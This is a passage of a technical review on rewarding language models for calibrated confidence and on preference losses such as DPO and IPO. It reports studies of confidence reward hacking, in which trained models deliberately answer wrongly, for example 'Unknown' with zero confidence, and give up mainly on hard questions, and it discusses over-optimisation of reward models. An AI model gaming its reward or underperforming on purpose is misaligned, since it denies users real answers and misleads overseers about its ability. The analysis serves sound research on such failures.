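This distinction is useful for describing a model, but the score creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1. Suppose the most likely answer has a chance p of being right, and the model gives it probability Q and puts the rest on "I don't know". The expected score is Q²(2p - 1), which is highest at Q = 1 if p is above one half and at Q = 0 if p is below one half. If p is 0.7, the model scores 0.40 on average by putting all its probability on the answer, but only 0.20 by putting 0.7 on the answer and 0.3 on "I don't know". Burns says the score is deliberately not a proper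 scoring rule, because it is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, not to elicit probabilities. But a model trained to maximise it would express no intermediate uncertainty.

Burns applied the score to six small open models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. The highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, for a model with 68% accuracy on the same questions. A model can score below zero without making confident errors. If it spreads its probability evenly over four answers and "I don't know", it scores (0.2 - 0.6) × 0.8 = -0.32, which is lower than most of the scores on several of those benchmarks.

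### When the training algorithm changes the score

Even a proper reward can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of events that depend on chance, such as the result of an experiment. The reward was minus the log loss, so honest reports should have earned the highest reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own true probability, GRPO drove every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values allowed. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced it to 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which do not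 use this division, also gave well-calibrated predictions.

The division has this effect because the spread of the rewards depends on what happened. Suppose a group's predictions all lie close to q, with a small spread s. If the event happens, the rewards ln q have a standard deviation of about s/q. If it does not, the rewards ln(1 - q) have one of about s/(1 - q). When q is above one half, the second is larger, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for having been too confident. For an event with true probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the prediction is normally p/q - (1 - p)/(1 - q), which is zero at q = p. After the division it becomes approximately

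(p - (1 - p))/s = (2p - 1)/s.

This slope no longer depends on q and is positive whenever p is above one half, so training raises the prediction until it reaches the limit. In effect, GRPO turns log loss into absolute error. The same approximation gives the same slope for the Brier score, and Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they calculated GRPO's estimates for that reward.

They also trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether reducing the activity of a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, and removing the division lowered it to 0.036. Accuracy stayed at 67% to 68%, so a right-or-wrong score would hardly have revealed the problem.

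This result is separate from the incentive to guess. If a question has one fixed answer and the reward is 1 or 0, the division multiplies the adjustments for all sampled responses by the same positive number. This changes how much each question counts in training, but not which responses to it become more likely. Removing the division therefore restores honest probabilities only if the reward was already a proper score.

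## Rewarding a model for its stated confidence

Developers can reward a language model for its stated confidence by asking it for the probability that its answer is right and scoring that probability with a proper scoring rule. But a proper rule guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only when the forecaster cannot influence the event. A language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The reward therefore also has to favor correct answers.

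### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward with this property and call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

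z - (q - z)².

If a model states confidence q in its answer, the reward is 1 - (1 - q)² when the answer is right and -q² when it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9 these rewards are 0.99 and -0.81, and at 0.3 they are 0.51 and -0.09.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected Brier score is (q - p)² + p(1 - p), so the expected reward is

p - p(1 - p) - (q - p)² = p² - (q - p)².

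For any answer, the last term is zero only when q = p, so stating an honest confidence earns the most. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. With honest confidence, three possible answers that are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time earn 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 on average.

RLCR does not teach a model to abstain. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, that reply earns at most zero, when the stated confidence is zero, and any answer with some chance of being right can earn more on average. The model should still give its best guess, but now with a low confidence, so the user knows not to rely on it.

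### RLCR against right-or-wrong training

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They used the GRPO training algorithm but left out its division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found to cause overconfidence.

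They trained a second copy on the right-or-wrong reward (RLVR) and asked it for its confidence only at test time. A third system combined the RLVR model with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that predicted whether the model's answers were right. The HotpotQA test questions included both paragraphs needed to answer them. The last two columns show averages over six other test sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

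| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model was almost certain of nearly every answer, so its ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate. RLVR still lowered the ECE on this task from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 points while confidence stayed high. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

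This pattern does not hold for every model. With Qwen3-8B, RLVR raised the ECE slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.29 on the other tasks. With OLMo-2-7B, it lowered the ECE from 0.79 to 0.38 on HotpotQA and left it unchanged at 0.48 on the other tasks. The paper's summary that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is too broad. RLCR had a lower ECE than RLVR in all of these comparisons.

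A model that answered 62.1% of questions correctly and always stated 0.62 would also have an ECE near zero, but its Brier score would be 0.24. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, so varying its confidence between questions helped, but only a little. On CommonsenseQA, the RLVR model seemed well calibrated because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question, which happened to match the roughly 90% accuracy that every model had there.

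When the training data were mathematics problems, the separate classifier did better than RLCR. RLCR and RLVR had almost the same accuracy on the mathematics tests (72.7% and 72.9%). RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for RLVR, but the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR. However, running a second large model roughly doubles the compute, and RLCR had a lower ECE on unfamiliar tasks (0.25 against 0.33).

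Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model's instructions lowered its ECE only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere.

### When a wrong answer pays

RLCR works because the Brier score has the right weight. If the reward is z - k(q - z)², the expected reward for an honest report is

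p - kp(1 - p).

At k = 2 and p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.3 - 2 × 0.21 = -0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets exactly 0, which is higher. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. With k = 2, the deliberately wrong answer gives a higher reward whenever p is below one half. For any k above 1, the threshold is 1 - 1/k.

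The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under four schemes. Any negative number is worse than a deliberate error.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier, k = 1 | Correctness minus Brier, k = 2 | Correctness minus log loss | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | -0.08 | -0.23 | -0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | -0.12 | -0.31 | -0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | -0.19 | -0.25 |
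| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | -0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | -0.09 |

With log loss at full weight, a real attempt earns less than a deliberate error unless p, the probability that the attempt is right, is above about 0.65. With the Brier score alone, a real attempt earns as much as a deliberate error only if it is certain to be right.

There is a simple test for any such reward. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and suppose that honesty maximises the expected reward. An honest report then earns p f(p) + (1 - p) g(p). When p rises slightly, the reported confidence changes too, but at the honest report a small change in confidence has no effect on the expected reward. The slope is therefore just

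f(p) - g(p).

A right answer earns f and a wrong answer earns g, both of which depend on the stated confidence. If f is never below g, better answers always earn at least as much as worse ones. Under a proper rule, f rises with confidence and g falls, so it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero.

For the Brier score with weight k, those two rewards are 1 - k and 0, so k can be at most 1. Log loss fails at any positive weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. It can pass if the model cannot state very low confidences. Tan and colleagues set the lowest possible confidence at 1/202 and gave log loss a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which is just small enough to pass.

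### Models that stop trying

Damani and colleagues first tested for reward gaming in a task designed to encourage it. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "-1", which was always wrong. When the reward was correctness minus log loss, the model soon answered "-1" with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of zero and a perfect ECE. With RLCR's reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

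The same log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. But when Damani and colleagues removed the reward for correctness and continued training an RLVR-trained model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero.

Tan and colleagues found a less obvious form of gaming, in which a model gives up mainly on hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model in the same family, on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Losing a relevant paragraph made a question harder. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

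| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus log loss, k = 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus log loss, k = 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model trained with the Brier reward at k = 2 gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than a model trained on correctness only. Late in training, some models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss such a drop in right answers if accuracy over the whole dataset rises during training.

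The theory predicts the incentive but not how much it will change a model's behavior. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the k = 2 Brier reward and the full-weight log reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every difficulty level. On BigMath, an easier set, the k = 2 reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at every level, even on hard problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differ. One possibility is that the model learns to exploit the loophole only if it happens to produce some low-confidence wrong answers early in training.

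A reward that passes the test can still reduce accuracy. The Brier-log hybrid, a strictly proper reward that always favours the likelier answer, lowered it from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy DeepMath-103K problems. With the other rewards that passed, accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of correctness-only training on every dataset.

### An average of many exams

RLCR's reward is also an average of exam scores under the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. In an exam with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 - t), and abstaining earns 0. If the model states a confidence q, a program can enter its answer in every exam with a threshold below q and abstain in the rest. Averaging the scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 - t) on threshold t, gives RLCR's reward.

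A right answer earns 1 in each exam entered, so its weighted total is the integral of 2(1 - t) from 0 to q, which is 2q - q². This equals 1 - (1 - q)², the RLCR reward for a right answer. For a wrong answer, the weight cancels the denominator of the penalty, so the total is the integral of -2t from 0 to q, which is -q², the RLCR reward for a wrong answer.

This view explains why a deliberate error gains nothing. A model that states a confidence of zero abstains from every exam and earns 0. A model that states its honest confidence answers only in the exams where answering has a positive expected score, so its expected reward is at least 0. Tan and colleagues prove that the same is true for any non-negative, continuous weights for which the reward for a right answer is finite. They also prove the converse, that every smooth reward that favours both honesty and the likelier answer is such an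 average, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers.

Every difference in confidence affects the average, unlike the score on an exam with a single threshold. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, whose only threshold is one half. Accuracy was 62.1% with both, but the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31 with the abstention reward and 0.03 with RLCR. They measured this by telling the abstaining model to answer every question and state a confidence, which it had not been trained to do.

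### Which errors a reward corrects fastest

Other weights give other proper rewards. Weighting every threshold equally gives the Brier-log hybrid, whose reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 - q) for a wrong one. Exams with high thresholds have very large penalties. RLCR's weights shrink these penalties but equal weights do not, so the hybrid penalizes confident errors much more.

Tan and colleagues order such rewards from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. The order is correctness only, a family they call Overconfidence-k, RLCR's reward, Underconfidence-k, and the hybrid. The next table compares some of them for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right. The last column gives the absolute value of the expected reward's slope at a stated confidence of 0.9, which measures how strongly training pushes the confidence back down.

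| Reward | Regret of saying 0.5 | Regret of saying 0.9 | Slope at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.17 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | 0.96 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 2.0 |

In the experiments, average confidence relative to accuracy mostly followed this order. On BigMath, the model trained only on correctness was the most overconfident. The model trained on Overconfidence-1000, whose slope at 0.9 is only about 0.04, was slightly less overconfident, and the models trained on RLCR's reward and on the hybrid were well calibrated. The trend was similar for most other combinations of model and dataset, though Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K was an exception, which Tan and colleagues attribute to many badly formatted responses.

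Tan and colleagues also suggest that a model uncertain about p, its chance of being right, has an incentive to shift its stated confidence towards the error with the smaller penalty. This cannot explain the results for the proper rewards in the table, because under a proper rule the best report is still the model's average estimate of p. More likely, the models start out overconfident, and a reward with a small slope at high confidence removes less of that overconfidence in a finite amount of training.

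### Training the confidence but not the answer

Another way to prevent gaming is to fix the answer before the reward applies. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer a question first, then treat that answer as part of the prompt and train only the confidence that follows. The reward is the negative log loss of that confidence. If this reward were applied to the whole response, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive the same reward as a correct answer with full confidence, but here the model cannot change its answer to increase its reward.

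The method keeps q between a small constant and 1 minus that constant, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. All reports below the lower limit then receive the same reward. This has little effect here because the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trivia questions and reported substantially better calibration, including on medical and common-sense questions that were not in its training. Before this training, the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.35 on the trivia questions and answered 63% of them correctly. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer.

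Holding the answer fixed protects accuracy but prevents the same training run from improving it. Damani and colleagues tried a variant on HotpotQA, starting from the RLVR model and applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the ECE fell to 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere. But the model had mostly learned its average accuracy: its AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.53, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than stating 0.62 every time. Damani and colleagues suspect that RLVR had made the model a poor starting point, so the result may not hold for a model without that training, such as the one used in *Rewarding Doubt*.

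### A second confidence, for the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for two confidences, a in its answer and r in the reasoning that led to it. The grader checks only the answer. They subtract λ₁(a - r)² from RLCR's reward when the answer is right and λ₂r² when it is wrong. The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

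They trained several models on mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics sets and six others, including trivia and science.

| Model | Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
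| Llama-8B | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

For the Llama model, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was 7 points below RLVR's, a much larger gap than in the original experiments. The theorem guarantees that the reward does not favour worse answers, but not that training will produce equally good ones.

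RL-ARC improves on RLCR in every column, but it does so with a reward that is no longer proper. Suppose the model can choose a and r freely. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best report is

a = p/(1 + M), where M = λ₁λ₂p(1 - p)/(λ₁p + λ₂(1 - p)).

With both weights equal to 1 and p = 0.7, M is 0.21, so the model should state a confidence of 0.58 in its answer and 0.40 in its reasoning. The expected reward is then p²/(1 + M), which rises with p, so the most likely answer is still the best one to give, but a fully trained model would understate its confidence.

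As with focal loss, this bias helps if the model would otherwise be overconfident, and these models were overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, RL-ARC and RLCR had the same AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B (0.54) and for the Llama model (0.64). For these two models, RL-ARC's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones no better than RLCR's, and its lower ECE probably came from lower confidence overall. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC improved slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

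An ablation on the unfamiliar tasks supports the same conclusion. With only the penalty for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than with both penalties. With only the penalty for right answers, the ECE was 0.21, about the same as RLCR's 0.20. In theory, a model that faces only the penalty for wrong answers could avoid it by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, and still report a = p. The lower ECE suggests that the models did not fully separate the two numbers. If a model always gives them the same value, a penalty with λ₂ = 1 lowers the best report to 0.54 when p = 0.7.

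### Probabilities for several answers

At most one answer to a question can be right, so a model's confidences in different answers should sum to no more than 1. RLCR does not directly enforce this, because it scores one answer at a time. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added the averages. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks.

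A model could instead state a probability for each possible answer. The many-class Brier reward is 2q_y - S, where q_y is the probability given to the right answer and S is the sum of the squared probabilities. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model earns an average of 0.38 by reporting them honestly and 0 by putting all the probability on the first answer. The model has no separate choice of answer to exploit, because the reward always depends on the probability given to the right one.

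Listing and scoring every possible answer is easy for multiple-choice questions, but Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical for open ones. The model could list just a few answers instead, but scoring only their calibration would bring the loophole back, since the model could list absurd answers and give each a probability of zero. Tan and colleagues point to a 1966 scheme by Shuford, Albert and Massengill that adds a constant bonus to the calibration score if the right answer is on the list.

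Reinforcement learning can also train the probabilities with which a model chooses between fixed options, without asking it to state them. Suppose the model samples option i with probability q_i, and the reward is z_i - q_i, where z_i is 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. A standard policy-gradient update multiplies this reward by the slope of ln q_i with respect to the model's parameters. Averaged over the options the model might sample, the update is

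sum of q_i (z_i - q_i) × slope of ln q_i = sum of (z_i - q_i) × slope of q_i,

because the slope of ln q_i is the slope of q_i divided by q_i. The many-class Brier score is the sum of (z_i - q_i)², and its slope is -2 times the sum on the right. The average update therefore lowers the Brier score, following exactly half its gradient.

Subtracting the probability q_i from the reward changes where training leads. Suppose the options are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the model already samples them at those rates. With a reward of z_i alone, training pushes the model towards always choosing the first option. With z_i - q_i, each option earns zero on average and the probabilities stay where they are. If the model chose the first option 60% of the time, that option's average reward would be -0.1, and training would make it less common.

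The result holds only if the algorithm treats the q_i in the reward as a constant. If it also differentiated that term, it would maximise the average reward, which is highest when each probability is halfway between its true value and an equal share. In the example, the probabilities would settle at 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27. The average reward is a poor measure of progress because it is zero for a perfectly honest model. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled option is harmless, but dividing by the spread of the rewards can distort the result, as it did for Bereket and Leskovec.

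The identity also covers only the choice of option. If the model reasons first, any chain of reasoning that leads to honest probabilities receives zero reward on average, whether it was informative or useless, so the model has no incentive to reason better. RLCR provides one, because better reasoning raises the chance p of being right and therefore the expected reward, p².

### Small models and imperfect graders

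These experiments all used small open models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly short answers that a program or another model could check. They do not show whether a much larger model would find loopholes more easily, or whether confidence learned on trivia and mathematics would remain reliable in long documents, where some claims are right and others wrong.

The grader's mistakes also affect which confidence is rewarded. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because of unusual wording, and accepts 5% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right, the best confidence to report is the chance that the grader will accept it, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815. An ECE measured with the same grader would not reveal this distortion. Tan and colleagues list this kind of noise as a limitation of their work. Damani and colleagues reduced it in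 mathematics by keeping only problems with numerical answers, but on HotpotQA they required an exact match with the reference answer.

Tan and colleagues also leave partial credit to future work, and RLCR's guarantee does not carry over to it unchanged. If z can be any mark between 0 and 1, with mean m, the expected reward is

m - (variance of the marks) - (q - m)².

The model still does best by stating its expected mark, but the variance of the mark now affects which answer it is rewarded for giving. An answer that always gets a mark of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.6. An answer that gets full marks 75% of the time and nothing otherwise has a higher expected mark, 0.75, but subtracting the variance of 0.1875 leaves an expected reward of about 0.56. Training would therefore favour the safe, partly correct answer over the one with the higher expected mark.

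## Learned graders and preference losses

A program can check the answer to a math problem, but not whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible. For tasks like these, developers ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then grades the language model's responses during further training. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Fitting a reward model is a two-class problem, so it uses the same surrogate losses, with the same effects on confidence. A well-fitted reward model can still give high grades to bad responses, because the people it imitates make mistakes and because the language model, as it trains, produces responses unlike the ones those people judged.

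### Fitting rewards to comparisons

A reward model r gives each response a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response the judge chose. This is the logistic loss, with the reward gap r(chosen) - r(rejected) as the margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as ordinary binary classification, where the input is a pair of responses and the label is the winner. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every reward does not change the predictions.

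The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the preference. If 70% of judges prefer A, the best gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If all of them prefer A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. With one judgement per pair, every preference in the dataset is unanimous, so the gaps can keep growing, as scores do on hard labels. Using the share of judges who prefer A as a soft target prevents this.

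The gap measures how much judges agree, not how much better the preferred response is. If every judge finds A slightly better than B, the gap that minimizes the loss is infinite. If 70% of judges find A far better and the rest find it slightly worse, that gap is 0.85.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that all responses fit on one scale. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the reward gaps add up to 1.69, so A should beat C 84% of the time. If C instead beats A 70% of the time, no set of rewards can describe the cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. Tang and colleagues suggest modelling the preference for each pair directly in such cases. Even without the Bradley-Terry assumption, a reward fitted with squared error is, apart from its scale and an added constant, the share of comparisons that a response would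 win against a randomly drawn rival.

### The same losses without a reward model

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started as. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's own responses y, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to y. The model that maximises this objective has probabilities proportional to

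π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting gives

r(A) - r(B) = βρ, where ρ = ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) - ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The language model's probabilities therefore determine the reward gap, βρ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) puts this gap into the logistic loss and trains the language model on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) describes the DPO objective as a smooth convex approximation to the 0-1 loss on this gap.

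Tang and colleagues show that other direct methods use other familiar surrogates. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses squared error, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss. No method on their list used exponential loss, so they tested a new one that did. They require each loss to have a negative slope at zero, the condition Bartlett and colleagues proved for classification. In the table, g stands for βρ.

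| Loss | Method | Best g, all judges agree | Best g, 70% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + exp(-g)) | DPO | no finite value | 0.85 |
| (1 - g)² | IPO | 1 | 0.40 |
| max(0, 1 - g) | SLiC | 1 or more | 1 |
| exp(-g) | none | no finite value | 0.42 |

Definitions of IPO differ by a factor of two. *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes the IPO loss as (ρ - 1/(2β))², so the target for g is one half instead of 1. The original SLiC also has a term that raises the probability of the preferred response. According to the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024), only this term remains once the gap is large enough, and the loss stops lowering the probability of the rejected response.

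### How certain the model becomes

The model's confidence depends on β as well as on the loss. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 70% of judges prefer A. With β = 1, the best DPO model gives A a probability of 0.70, which matches the judges. With β = 0.1, the same preference requires ρ = 8.5, and the probability of A rises to 0.9998. IPO in Tang and colleagues' form gives A a probability of 0.60 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 0.1. A language model trained on preferences can therefore give a probability close to 1 to a response that 30% of judges reject, even though the loss fits their judgements perfectly.

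Unanimous preferences make the difference between the losses clearer. Tang and colleagues use an example from the paper that introduced IPO, in which the first of three responses always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. With β = 1, the results are as follows:

- squared error settles at probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15;
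- the hinge loss, trained in small steps, stops at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09;
- logistic and exponential loss keep moving probability to the first response, which approaches 1.

With logistic loss, a larger β slows the movement away from the reference model but does not stop it, so the intended penalty fails. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. The problem is less serious when judges disagree, because the gap that minimizes DPO's loss is then finite.

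The preferred response can also become less likely as the gap widens. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can decrease while both fall, as long as the rejected response's falls faster. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) analyzes DPO's gradients and finds that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. The analysis is theoretical and leaves experiments to later work.

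### What comparisons of the losses found

In practice, the choice of loss mattered less than these examples suggest, and less than choosing β well. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses, a range of values of β and two learning rates, and tested each model every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. An 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the results. All six losses reached a similar best win rate at a similar KL divergence, and exponential loss had a slight lead that may be due to chance. In a second test, a PaLM-2 language model compared 2,000 summaries and again rated the methods about equally.

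In the first test, the best β was about 1 for squared error and its truncated version, and closer to 10 for the other losses. The difference comes partly from how each loss, f, behaves near zero. When the model has barely changed, every smooth loss acts like squared error, combining a push towards the preferred response with a penalty on ρ². The penalty's strength relative to the push is proportional to β|f''(0)/f'(0)|. The ratio of derivatives is 1 for squared error and one half for logistic loss, so DPO, which uses logistic loss, needs about twice the β for the same relative penalty. Exponential loss also has a ratio of 1 but did best with a larger β than squared error, so behaviour at larger gaps matters too.

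Direct methods also restrain the model less than their derivation suggests. The penalty on ρ² applies to responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence depends on the responses that the trained model produces. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model in theory. Tang and colleagues show that before the model reaches that optimum, training can lower the dataset penalty while the KL divergence rises. In their experiments, the two quantities moved together only while the model stayed close to its starting point.

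### Fitting errors and judging errors

A reward model makes a fitting error when it differs from the judgements it should predict. When those judgements differ from the real quality of the responses, the error is a judging error. The theory of surrogate losses concerns only fitting errors. With a classification-calibrated loss, a flexible enough model and enough data, the reward model will agree with the majority of judges about which response is better.

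More data and a better loss do not correct judging errors. If 70% of judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the wrong answer a reward 0.85 higher. Replacing human judges with a written rubric does not remove the problem. The WildBench rubric, as Kalai and colleagues noted, can give a made-up answer a higher score than an admission of uncertainty.

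Fitting errors can be small on the comparison data and large after training, because training shifts the model toward responses with high rewards. Suppose ordinary responses have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model grades them perfectly. One response in a thousand is worthless but has a feature that gives it the highest reward. On randomly chosen pairs, the reward model's rankings match a perfect judge's 99.8% of the time. A developer now samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward (best-of-n sampling).

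| Responses sampled | Chance of keeping a worthless one | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table, but the average quality peaks at about 30 samples and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this over-optimisation, a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

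### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would require new judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), avoided this by replacing the judges with a "gold" reward model. It supplied the labels for training proxy reward models, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

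The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

gold score = d(a - b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b - 1) and is back at its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is a gain of 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain is gone at 55.

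Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount, as measured by the gap between proxy and gold scores. At a given KL divergence, a penalty on the divergence raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in this set-up the penalty worked no better than stopping early.

The gold model is correct by definition in these experiments, so they contain fitting errors but no judging errors. The experiments show that over-optimisation can happen even with perfect judges. With human judges, the true reward could start to fall earlier, or the judges might not notice the fall.

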